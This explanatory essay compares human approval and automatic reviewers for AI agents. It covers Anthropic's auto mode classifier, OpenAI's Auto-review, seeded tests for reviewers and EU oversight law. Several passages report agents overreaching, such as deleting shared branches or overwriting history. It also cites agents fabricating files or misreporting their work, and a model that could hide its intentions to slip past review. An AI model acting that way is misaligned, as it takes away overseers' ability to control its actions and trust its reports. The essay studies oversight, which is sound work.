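Weber and Taneja ran a small pilot with 40 to 60 prompts in each arm. One AI model answered the prompts using an openly available collection of professional material, and another scored the answers from 0 to 1 on six qualities, such as staying faithful to the sources and giving a realistic next step. The average score was 0.717 with a plain search of the collection and 0.957 when the system had first turned the material into explicit guidance on method and style.

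When they then changed the topic of the prompts, the average fell to 0.930. The system restored it to 0.957 by switching to a method that combines several candidate answers.

This pilot tests output quality, not the safety of promotion. It reports no correction rates or promotions and does not compare the harm done with and without a checkpoint. A model assigned the scores, which have no confidence intervals and were not checked against human ratings. Weber and Taneja say that the pilot illustrates the mechanisms and does not establish a general result.

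One of its findings does matter for the promotion rule. On the new topic, the score for giving a clear, realistic next step was only 0.770, although the average was still 0.930. An organisation that sets a minimum only for the average score could promote an agent that is weak in a quality the task requires, so it should set a minimum for each quality that matters.

### One record for each task

There is better evidence for keeping a separate record for each kind of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents speed up the company's own research and where their performance is uneven. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without human help on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, compared with 25% of tasks that involved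 writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

A combined record would hide this difference. If an agent did 90 monitoring tasks and 10 coding tasks at those rates, its overall success rate would be about 74%. A manager who relied on that figure might let the agent write serving code alone, although it would fail at three in four of those tasks. Unaided success rates differ from correction rates, and many failures are harmless, but the gap is large enough that a single record for the whole agent is a bad basis for removing a checkpoint.

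Even the record for one task can improve without the agent getting better. OpenAI's estimate of agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. But The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed, so better choices about what to delegate may explain part of the rise. Similarly, if the bank's staff learn to handle the difficult payments themselves, the agent's correction rate will fall and it may earn promotion. If the staff then hand the difficult payments back, the agent will handle them without a reviewer, even though it earned its promotion on easy ones.

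A record also describes only a particular version of the agent. Thareja and colleagues caution that their results depend on the agent and model they used, both of which change quickly. Weber and Taneja's system can retrain the model on the corrections it has collected. It rejects an update that lowers the quality scores, but the promotion rule does not require a new record after an update that passes. Hsu and colleagues' requirement to retest after a material change is safer, because a new model can make mistakes that the old one did not.

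A record for a narrowly defined skill is more relevant but takes longer to build. With windows of 50 outputs, an agent can be promoted after 200 outputs at the earliest. An agent that repairs 100 payments a day would reach 200 in two days, while one that files five regulatory reports a week would need 40 weeks. Some of the most consequential actions are too rare for an agent to earn autonomy this way.

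### How few corrections are enough

The ceiling should depend on what a mistake costs. The bank's costs, as given earlier, are $1 for a review, $20 for a wrong note and $4,000 for a wrong payment. If each correction prevents one such loss, reviews save money on average when reviewers correct more than 1 in 20 notes or more than 1 in 4,000 payments. The bank would need far more than 50 reviewed payments to show that the correction rate for payments was below 1 in 4,000.

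Weber and Taneja's formula also weights all corrections equally, so fixing the wording of a payment reference counts as much as stopping a payment to a stranger. The agent in the table could have reduced its corrections from nine to two by learning the bank's preferred wording, while still sending one payment to the wrong account in every window. The bank should count serious errors separately and set a much lower ceiling for them.

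### When the reviewer stops checking

Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate may reflect either a competent agent or a reviewer who has stopped checking carefully. The table of invented payments fits both explanations. Suppose the agent gets 9 of every 50 payments wrong throughout. The reviewer catches all nine in the first window, then seven, five, four, three and two as their attention fades. The correction rate falls from 18% to 4%, as before, and the agent meets both correction conditions while still getting 18% of payments wrong. The improvement condition does not prevent this, because a tiring reviewer produces the same decline as an agent that learns.

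An automatic quality score could reveal the problem if it were independent of the reviewer, but some scores are not. For example, one that Weber and Taneja suggest measures how closely an output resembles examples that people have approved. If people approved those examples carelessly, the scorer may give high scores to outputs with the same mistakes.

Their remedy is to monitor the reviewer's engagement and periodically plant wrong but harmless proposals, known as seeded tests. If the bank seeds 20 wrong payments and the reviewer stops five, the estimated catch rate is 25%. Dividing the measured correction rate of 4% by 25% gives an estimated error rate of 16%, close to the true 18% and well above the ceiling. The estimate is reliable only if the reviewer catches seeded and real errors at similar rates. A reviewer may easily spot an extra zero in the amount but miss two swapped digits in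 an account number, so the bank should seed the kinds of mistakes its agent makes.

Weber and Taneja recommend these tests but leave them out of the promotion formula, so a skill can meet every condition without anyone having tested the reviewer. They also do not say what catch rate is good enough. The bank could add a minimum catch rate to the formula and discard any window in which the reviewer falls below it. This would delay the agent's promotion, and until the reviewer improved, most wrong payments would still get past review.

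## The view that an automatic reviewer should replace the human

A bank whose human reviewer misses most wrong payments can try to improve the reviewer or replace the reviewer with a program. Anthropic argues in detail for the second option in its defence of the classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode.

The case for an automatic reviewer depends on how carefully people review. Someone who read every command and understood what it would do might well do better than the classifier, but Anthropic argues that few users review like that and that many have found ways to avoid reviewing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with nearly all checks turned off. Trębacz and colleagues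 found a similar habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users had exempted every command that begins with "python", which also allows almost anything.

For users who no longer answer permission prompts, the realistic alternative to an automatic reviewer is no reviewer. For users who still answer them, Anthropic cites an experiment in which paid testers stopped 13.6% of planted dangerous commands and auto mode stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of its individual permission requests. This gap is what one would expect if people review plans carefully and approve individual requests with little thought, though plans may simply need changing more often than commands do.

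### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that file reads and edits in the project folder skip the classifier because reading changes nothing and the user can review edits later through version control. The user's own rules decide some other actions in advance. But auto mode suspends any rule it recognises as broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, since that rule would exempt the most dangerous commands from review.

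The classifier checks everything else up to twice. In the first check, it answers only yes or no and is instructed to block if in doubt. The action runs unless the classifier flags it, in which case the classifier reviews the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. The second check is slower and costs more, and is meant to correct false alarms from the first.

In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a repository). Claude listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The classifier first compares an action like this with its block rules, including one against irreversible destruction. It then looks for an exception, such as the one for deleting jobs that Claude itself created in the session. Finally, it checks whether the user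 authorised the action. Auto mode would block this deletion because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

The classifier treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and it treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction. Anthropic explains that a user who wants to lift a block must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch whose history a command would overwrite. The approval normally covers only that action. The classifier also enforces restrictions that users add in conversation, such as "don't push". But it finds them by rereading the conversation each time, so a restriction can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long session to save space.

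The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision, and it withholds the contents because they may include hostile instructions. As a result, the classifier sometimes cannot determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job by its number, for example, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. But the classifier receives earlier actions as well as the current one, so it may be able to connect the copying of the invoices with their later publication.

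When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. In an unattended run, usually nobody is there to ask, so the blocked action doesn't run and Claude carries on with the rest.

### The tests of March 2026

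Anthropic tested the classifier for false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and for misses on 52 real actions in which Claude had overreached and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| Test | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overreaching actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

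Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because its agent really attempted those 52 actions. It is also the least certain figure. Seventeen percent of 52 is nine misses, which gives a 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) of about 9% to 30% for the share of overreaching actions the classifier misses. The interval for the synthetic leaks is narrower, at 4.4% to 7.3%, but those cases were invented.

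Those intervals account only for chance, and the 52 cases have other weaknesses. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so overreach that nobody noticed is missing. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first check and to decide what the classifier should see, and a system usually does better on cases used to tune it than on new ones.

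In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged what the user had authorised. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic reworded the classifier's instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

The table also shows that the second check lets through some harmful actions that the first would have stopped. If one action in 1,000 were harmful (an invented rate), then over 10,000 actions the second check would prevent about 800 false alarms and let through about one more harmful action. That is a good trade if a false alarm costs a dollar of someone's time and the harmful action is a $20 mistake in a case file, but not if the action is a $4,000 payment to the wrong person. At these rates, a bank would do better to use only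 the first check for payments and send whatever it flags to a person. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, recounts that an engineer at Nuro had begun building something like this before auto mode came out, with a small model that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a human reviewer.

Anthropic conceded in March that whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the user did before. Auto mode was a large improvement for someone who had turned all checks off, but "arguably a regression" for someone who reviewed every action carefully. Anthropic said it had built auto mode for people who had turned checks off, and for tasks where the added safety doesn't justify careful approval.

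### From preview to default

Five months later auto mode was the default for both groups. It had started on 24 March as an opt-in preview for Team subscribers, when Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) recommended using it in isolated environments. Anthropic added it to the Pro plan in May, according to its *Week 21* notes (2026). In early June Anthropic offered it, again as an option, to customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and on 10 July it became available to everyone. By then almost everyone at Anthropic was already using it, according to members of the Claude Code team.

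On 14 August Anthropic began starting new Claude Code sessions in auto mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user had already chosen another default. It delayed the change for Enterprise customers, developers who pay through its programming interface and customers of the big cloud platforms, to give their administrators about six weeks to review it. Anthropic's release notes (2026) show that auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan and provider by 28 September. The November edition of the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an outside guide, confirms this based on a check of the software. In late October Anthropic extended the default to most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and promised to email Enterprise administrators before making the same change for their organisations.

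Scripts that run Claude Code with no person present still start in Manual mode, as do organisations that use the health-data configuration. Anthropic had made auto mode the default for some script runs but reversed the change on 16 October. Claude Code now refuses any action in these runs that would have needed approval, unless the script's author has approved it in advance or chosen another mode.

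Anthropic still recommends that customers on the new default review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its documentation says that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and does not replace review of sensitive operations. The block rules stop production deployments by default, which gives some protection to users who never read that advice, but the classifier that enforces the rules sometimes makes mistakes.

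The customers Vorwerck interviewed have chosen for themselves which actions still need human approval. At Gusto, which sells software to small businesses, an engineer leaves auto mode when a session touches production systems and checks each action by hand, because "you're still responsible for what happens". An engineering manager at Garner Health has told auto mode not to approve messages to other people. The Nuro engineer goes back to manual approval when Claude comments on colleagues' code. All three use the automatic reviewer for most of their work and keep human approval for actions that are hard to undo, which is close to what the first view recommends.

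Vorwerck treats blocks in about 10% of Gusto's sessions as evidence that the classifier is useful, but false alarms alone could produce that figure. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block. Gusto would have to examine the blocked actions to know what the classifier prevented.

Besides changing who approves actions, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, although most developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Vorwerck reports that sessions now run nine times longer between interruptions. Users therefore have fewer chances to notice that the agent has misunderstood the task, and the block rules don't stop a harmless command that serves the wrong goal.

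### Auto-review in Codex

In OpenAI's version, Codex works inside a sandbox, an isolated area that limits which files it can change and, by default, blocks network access. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a second agent reviews a request only when the first asks to do something outside those limits. Auto mode doesn't require a sandbox, though it can run alongside one.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect of automatic review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. People would have had to review the other 720 under manual approval. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

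The two companies disagree about what a reviewer should see. OpenAI's reviewer reads the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions, and can look up missing facts, though it rarely does. This lets it check where a job number came from, but also exposes it to the persuasive explanations and hostile text that Anthropic withholds from its classifier. Anthropic found that adding this material made its classifier worse on the overreaching actions. It tested only one model on one small test set, so OpenAI's choice may still be right for its own reviewer.

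OpenAI sets a tighter limit on repeated refusals. Codex ends the current turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks the request again and can still refuse it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. The 99.3% covers three categories of attack. It falls to 90.2% when deletions and data tampering are included, though OpenAI says most of the additional misses were not serious. In a third test, the reviewer caught 96.1% of cases, but refusing any one action in a run counted as a catch. These figures don't show whether OpenAI's reviewer is better than Anthropic's, because the companies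 used different cases, and Anthropic's 17% comes from real ones.

To check that the reviewer wasn't too strict, OpenAI gave it requests that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. If some of those users had approved requests without reading them, the reviewer may have been right not to approve a few of the remaining 0.9%. The figures also date from April, when the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4. OpenAI announced in its release notes (2026) that it would remove this model from Codex at the end of August for users who sign in with ChatGPT, so the rates may not describe the reviewer those users have now.

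### The 11% that gets through

Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI tools, responded to Anthropic's announcement the next day. He agrees that constantly asking people to approve actions does not make them safe, but points out that auto mode would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. He worries most about prompt injection, and gives an example of an attack that he doesn't see how any version of auto mode could stop. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

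Anthropic's comparison with real users partly answers this objection. In the experiment, people let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as auto mode did. That result favours auto mode over manual approval, but Willison is comparing auto mode with fixed technical limits. An agent with no password for the production database cannot delete it, whatever the classifier decides. His point is stronger when an agent can try repeatedly. If each attempt at a harmful action had an independent 11% chance of passing, the chance of at least one success in three attempts would be about 30%. In practice the attempts would not be independent, since a classifier that has blocked an action once will probably block it again.

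Anthropic objects to relying on limits alone because they need upkeep. Someone has to configure a sandbox for each new thing the agent needs to do, and work that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. A fixed rule also can't distinguish a good reason for pushing code from a bad one. This is a fair argument for having a classifier, but not for leaving out limits that need little upkeep. Claude Code lets users write deny rules that hold in every mode, and Anthropic recommends them to anyone who wants a hard guarantee. Nuro's engineers use them to ban the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletes. OpenAI likewise advises users who see too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox before they loosen the reviewer.

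### Faults that the agent and its reviewer share

A second check adds little if it fails in the same places as the first. Claude Code sends its own review requests by default to Claude Sonnet 5, which is related to the model doing the work. If Sonnet 5 is unavailable, the session's own model usually judges the actions it proposed. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a study of Claude models as code reviewers, lists among its limitations that language models can favour outputs like their own, because it used Claude models to classify what other Claude models had written.

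The misses in Anthropic's March tests may be an example. An overeager agent takes a vague request as permission for drastic action, and in most of the misses the classifier made much the same mistake.

Both companies try to keep the agent and the reviewer separate. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent built to finish a task will tend to treat an approval checkpoint as one more obstacle, whereas a reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. These measures address persuasion and conflicting goals, but they do less to prevent errors when both models misunderstand "clean up" in the same way. Someone could measure how common this is by giving the same actions to reviewers from different developers and counting the misses they share.

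A model that deliberately hid its intentions would be a harder problem. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not protect against this, because the model could make a harmful request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, where nobody reviews its actions. The model could evade a human who saw only the same requests in much the same ways, so this risk supports adding monitoring more than bringing back approval prompts.

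### A vendor judging its own product

Anthropic sells the product it tested and has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. It reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. In its favour, it published the 17% miss rate and brought in outside testers, though Willison would still like more independent confirmation.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, worked with Anthropic on a two-week pilot that used synthetic attacks. Anthropic strengthened the classifier after seeing some of them, and the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set of attacks that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This suggests that the classifier had improved in general, not just on the attacks Apollo shared.

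Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in Claude Code and Codex. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But an average of only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models with auto mode's protections turned off, so their perfect score is very little evidence that the reviewer helps. The clearest evidence in this test that an automatic reviewer helps is from Codex, where 19.03% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol when it had full access instead of Auto-review.

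The 720 attempts came from 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If the runs of a scenario tend to end the same way, the test is closer to 72 trials, and no successes in 72 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time the comparison was published.

A company that adopts either product because of such figures has not yet tested it on its own work. Hsu and colleagues would require that test for Level 2 assurance, and an independent assessor for Level 3. Both are easier with a program than with a person. A human reviewer would soon suspect a test if given a thousand payments with planted errors, but a bank can run them through an automatic reviewer overnight and repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model. The errors can include the swapped digits that the bank's agent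 tends to produce.

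## The view that human approval should stay and be repaired

In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers answering permission prompts stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. People who want to keep human approval can accept that figure and attribute it to the prompts. A reviewer who sees one command at a time, hundreds of times a day, will probably miss many dangerous ones, but that doesn't show how well the same person would judge ten well-prepared decisions.

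Another reason to ask people is that they may know things an automatic reviewer has to infer or can't see. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had authorised, which the user already knows. A bank clerk may know that a customer phoned this morning to cancel a transfer, even if the call isn't in any record that an agent or automatic reviewer can read. On this view, people need to decide only on consequential actions, such as a $4,000 payment that nobody can reverse, under conditions that let them decide well.

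### How agents wear out their reviewers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that reviewers of current agents don't have such conditions. Users have to do their own work while supervising the agent. Supervising it means following its plan, tool choices and text, which arrive faster than anyone can read. When the agent asks for approval, the user has to switch from quick, habitual judgment to slow analysis, which people find hard in the middle of a task. Users also see the agent's proposal first, so they tend to start from it instead of forming their own answer.

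Mitchell and colleagues also make the stronger claim that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them, partly because they stop practising the work they have to check. The evidence for this is thinner, and much of it comes from older kinds of automation, from people who wrote essays with chatbots and from developers' own accounts. But the complaint about overload doesn't depend on this claim, because a prompt that leaves out what the reviewer needs is badly designed even if the reviewer's skills haven't declined.

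They also describe how poor review could make later review worse. A tired reviewer approves a plan because it reads well. If the developer counts that approval as a success when training the next version, the agent learns to write plans that read well, and the next reviewer has even less reason to stop and think. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility and do not show that it has happened. If it did, even developers who cared only about the agent's quality would have a reason to repair review, since careless approvals are bad training data.

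One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a task that is still running. Users of Claude Code have adapted, but about half of them did so by writing rules that let shell commands run without a prompt.

### Control without approval of every action

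An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), opposes developing any agent that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance, which is how it defines full autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues considered how the benefits and risks for 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and efficiency, change as people hand over more control. They found both gains and risks for efficiency, but concluded that the risks to privacy, safety and security grow with autonomy. They based these judgments on a review of products and literature, not on measurements.

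The argument supports containment at least as much as it supports approval. A payment agent that cannot exceed a spending cap or reach other systems is not fully autonomous by this definition, even if nobody approves its payments. The paper argues that people should keep some control, including the power to say no.

Its main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. This is a good argument for having a human decide when a mistake would be catastrophic. But those people had a second source of information, which a reviewer who sees only the agent's request lacks.

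### Who takes the blame

Some people would keep a clerk approving the bank's payments even if the clerk caught few errors, because someone should answer for a payment that goes astray, and the bank can question or discipline a clerk but not a model. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable but warns that the blame often falls on the wrong ones. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense.

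Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and the presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

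In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had misidentified her, Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking, and the safety driver had been looking down. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the driver.

Operators are not always blamed for accidents. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. By the time the story became public, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. To blame the right person, a company therefore needs logs detailed enough to reconstruct what the reviewer saw.

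The argument from responsibility supports keeping a checkpoint only where reviewers have the time, information and authority to refuse; otherwise, it supports holding someone else responsible. If a prompt shows a command but not the folder it will delete, the person who clicks "approve" is in much the same position as the operators at Three Mile Island. The log will carry that person's name, which can deflect blame from the vendor who designed the prompt and the manager who expects 200 reviews a day. The bank could instead name whoever set the agent's limits and let it run unattended, since that person has more control over losses than a clerk working through a queue. Weber and Taneja's rule that a person must authorise each promotion, on the record, would identify them.

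### Fewer and larger decisions

If an agent groups 200 requests into ten batches, a reviewer with 100 minutes a day can spend ten minutes on each batch instead of thirty seconds on each request. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of grouping, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together. Software can check in advance anything that needs no judgment, such as whether an account number is valid. The reviewer may also notice a harmful combination of actions, such as copying invoices and publishing them, when both appear on the same page.

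People may pay more attention to larger decisions, as the higher rejection rate for plans in Claude Code suggests, but approving a plan gives them only weak control over what the agent does. According to Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to its actions, and it may not be. For payments, the bank could have the agent prepare the day's corrected transfers and send none until the clerk had reviewed them. Customers would wait longer, and the clerk would be tempted to skim a batch of 60 nearly identical payments.

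### Information that does not come from the agent

Agents sometimes give false accounts of their work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents that could not complete a task fabricated files or swapped in other sources without saying so. A reviewer therefore needs facts from the system the action will affect. In Hsu and colleagues' T2 tier, the approver must see the specific resource each action will change. For the transfer with two swapped digits, the clerk's screen could show the customer's original instruction beside the number the agent proposes.

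Having the agent explain more is a poor substitute. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which explanations made people trust an algorithm's recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong, and one in which people found it harder to spot the errors of a more transparent model. These experiments tested algorithms that make predictions, not agents, but a fluent justification from an agent could easily have the same effect.

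Reviewers can also record their own answer before they see the agent's. Green counts this among the more promising ways to improve people's decisions with algorithms, and it has some experimental support. The clerk would type the account number from the customer's instruction, and the software would compare it with the agent's. That would catch swapped digits very well, but it means doing part of the job twice, so it only makes sense for actions where a mistake would do the most harm. Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

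### Limits on workload

Studies of airport screeners, who look for weapons in X-ray images of bags, provide some evidence about fatigue. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to detect a smaller share of prohibited items after ten minutes. The share dropped by 2% at first, then faster as the shift went on. At a European airport studied by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, screeners usually change position about every 20 minutes.

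Reviewing payments differs from reading X-rays, and we can't tell from these studies how often a clerk should rest. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and an end to targets that reward staff for volume. But limiting reviewers' workload does little unless the bank also limits how many payments the agent proposes. If the queue keeps growing while the clerk rests, a manager will soon be tempted to drop the breaks. A bank whose clerk can carefully review 80 payments a day should let the agent propose only 80, hire another clerk, or exempt from review the payments that it can reverse or afford to lose.

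### A second reviewer

Two clerks who each catch 60% of harmful payments will together catch 84% if they fail independently. But clerks who read the same misleading summary will tend to miss the same errors, and each may relax because the other is also looking. The bank can reduce the problem by giving them different information and hiding the first clerk's verdict from the second. Mitchell and colleagues suggest an extra review for consequential actions, but cite no measurement of how much it adds. They also want reviewers who gain nothing from an approval.

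The other reviewer can be a program. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands. If its misses were independent of people's, adding a person who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands would lower the share missed to 9.5%, which hardly justifies the interruptions. Adding one who catches 60% would lower it to 4.4%. Repairing human review can therefore be worthwhile even where the program is the better reviewer, provided the person catches some of the commands the program misses.

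### Seeded tests at airports

A reviewer who almost never sees a harmful proposal can't tell whether they would notice one, and neither can their employer. Airports have the same problem with screeners, who almost never see a bomb. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing Threat Image Projection, which adds fictional images of guns and other threats to the X-rays that screeners examine.

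At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, software projects a stored image of a weapon onto the X-ray of a real bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was a test. If it was, the image disappears and the screener examines the bag again. The tests also let screeners see threats more often, which helps because people are worse at finding things they rarely see. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold.

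Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners over four years. A score from a handful of tests is mostly luck, because some images are much harder than others. When the tests were hard enough, about 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the screener, which took 214 tests on average.

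About 2.9% of the airport's images were tests. If a bank seeded payments at that rate and its clerk reviewed 100 a day, it would need about seven weeks to collect 100 tests and fifteen weeks to collect 214. The airport's figures depend on how much its screeners differed, so they are only a rough guide, but a small number of tests clearly isn't enough. In the earlier example, the clerk stopped five of 20 seeded payments, which is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 11% to 47%. With a measured correction rate of 4%, the agent's real error rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 36%.

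The scores predicted how well screeners found real items. The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items in their bags, and Buser and colleagues compared the results of 1,184 of these covert tests with the screeners' scores. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the projected ones, so seeded tests overstate how well reviewers perform.

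Realism may be part of the reason. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners thought about a third of such images looked unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, likewise warn that artificial-looking images may undermine the method. Scores also rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners had come to recognise the images. A bank should therefore change its seeded payments often. Its software must also cancel any that the clerk approves. The bank should also count false alarms, which the airport's data did not cover, because a clerk who refused every payment would otherwise get a perfect score.

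Shortening reviews and increasingly rare refusals are also signs of trouble, and they are easier to collect. Mitchell and colleagues would track both, but warn that this is workplace surveillance and that people learn to satisfy a measure once their employer judges them by it. For example, a clerk who has to spend 20 seconds on each payment can wait 20 seconds without reading it. Seeded tests are harder to pass without reading, and a run of misses can prompt a break or retraining before a real error gets through.

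### What the law requires

Legal rules on human oversight often require less than approval of every action. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that assess credit or job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing such a system must be able to override or reverse its output and stop it safely. A recital, or explanatory passage, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya mentions helping them decide "if, when and how to intervene". So the general duty is to make intervention possible. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. With some exemptions, nobody may act on such a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

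These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

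Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, comes closer to requiring a person in each decision. It restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Exceptions include decisions made with the person's explicit consent, but that person can then ask for a human to intervene. The rule covers an AI agent that rejects loan applications, but normally not a coding agent that fixes invoice software.

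Green points out that a rubber stamp may satisfy the letter of Article 22, but European and British regulators expect more. Under their guidance, reviewers should weigh all the relevant information, and a decision counts as solely automated if they agree with the algorithm too often. But frequent agreement may only mean that the agent is good, so seeded tests would be a better test.

Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the government published in January 2026, recommends human approval of selected actions, at significant checkpoints that organisations define. In the United States, the federal banking agencies issued guidance on model risk, SR 26-2, in April 2026. According to Hsu and colleagues, it excludes generative and agentic AI. The guidance therefore does not require approval or the ability to intervene for the bank's payment agent, although other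 banking law still applies.

### When required oversight protects a bad system

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that the policies can do harm. Officials who worry that an algorithm is inaccurate or unfair add a person who can override it, and then feel safe adopting it. But that person usually can't provide the protection the officials expect. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges often override algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score.

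Everyone else can then blame the overseer for the system's failures. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A company that sells an unreliable payment agent on the grounds that "a person approves everything" would be shifting blame to that person in the same way.

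Supporters of repair can answer part of this. Green's cases mostly involve predictions about people, where the overseer has to predict better than an algorithm that officials adopted for its accuracy. A developer who stops an agent from deleting the wrong folder only has to know which folder they meant. Green also mentions an exception, a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of its algorithm's errors. And Green does not want to let the algorithm decide alone. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its planned oversight works, and win public approval before starting. Green considers it an open empirical question how far better design can improve oversight.

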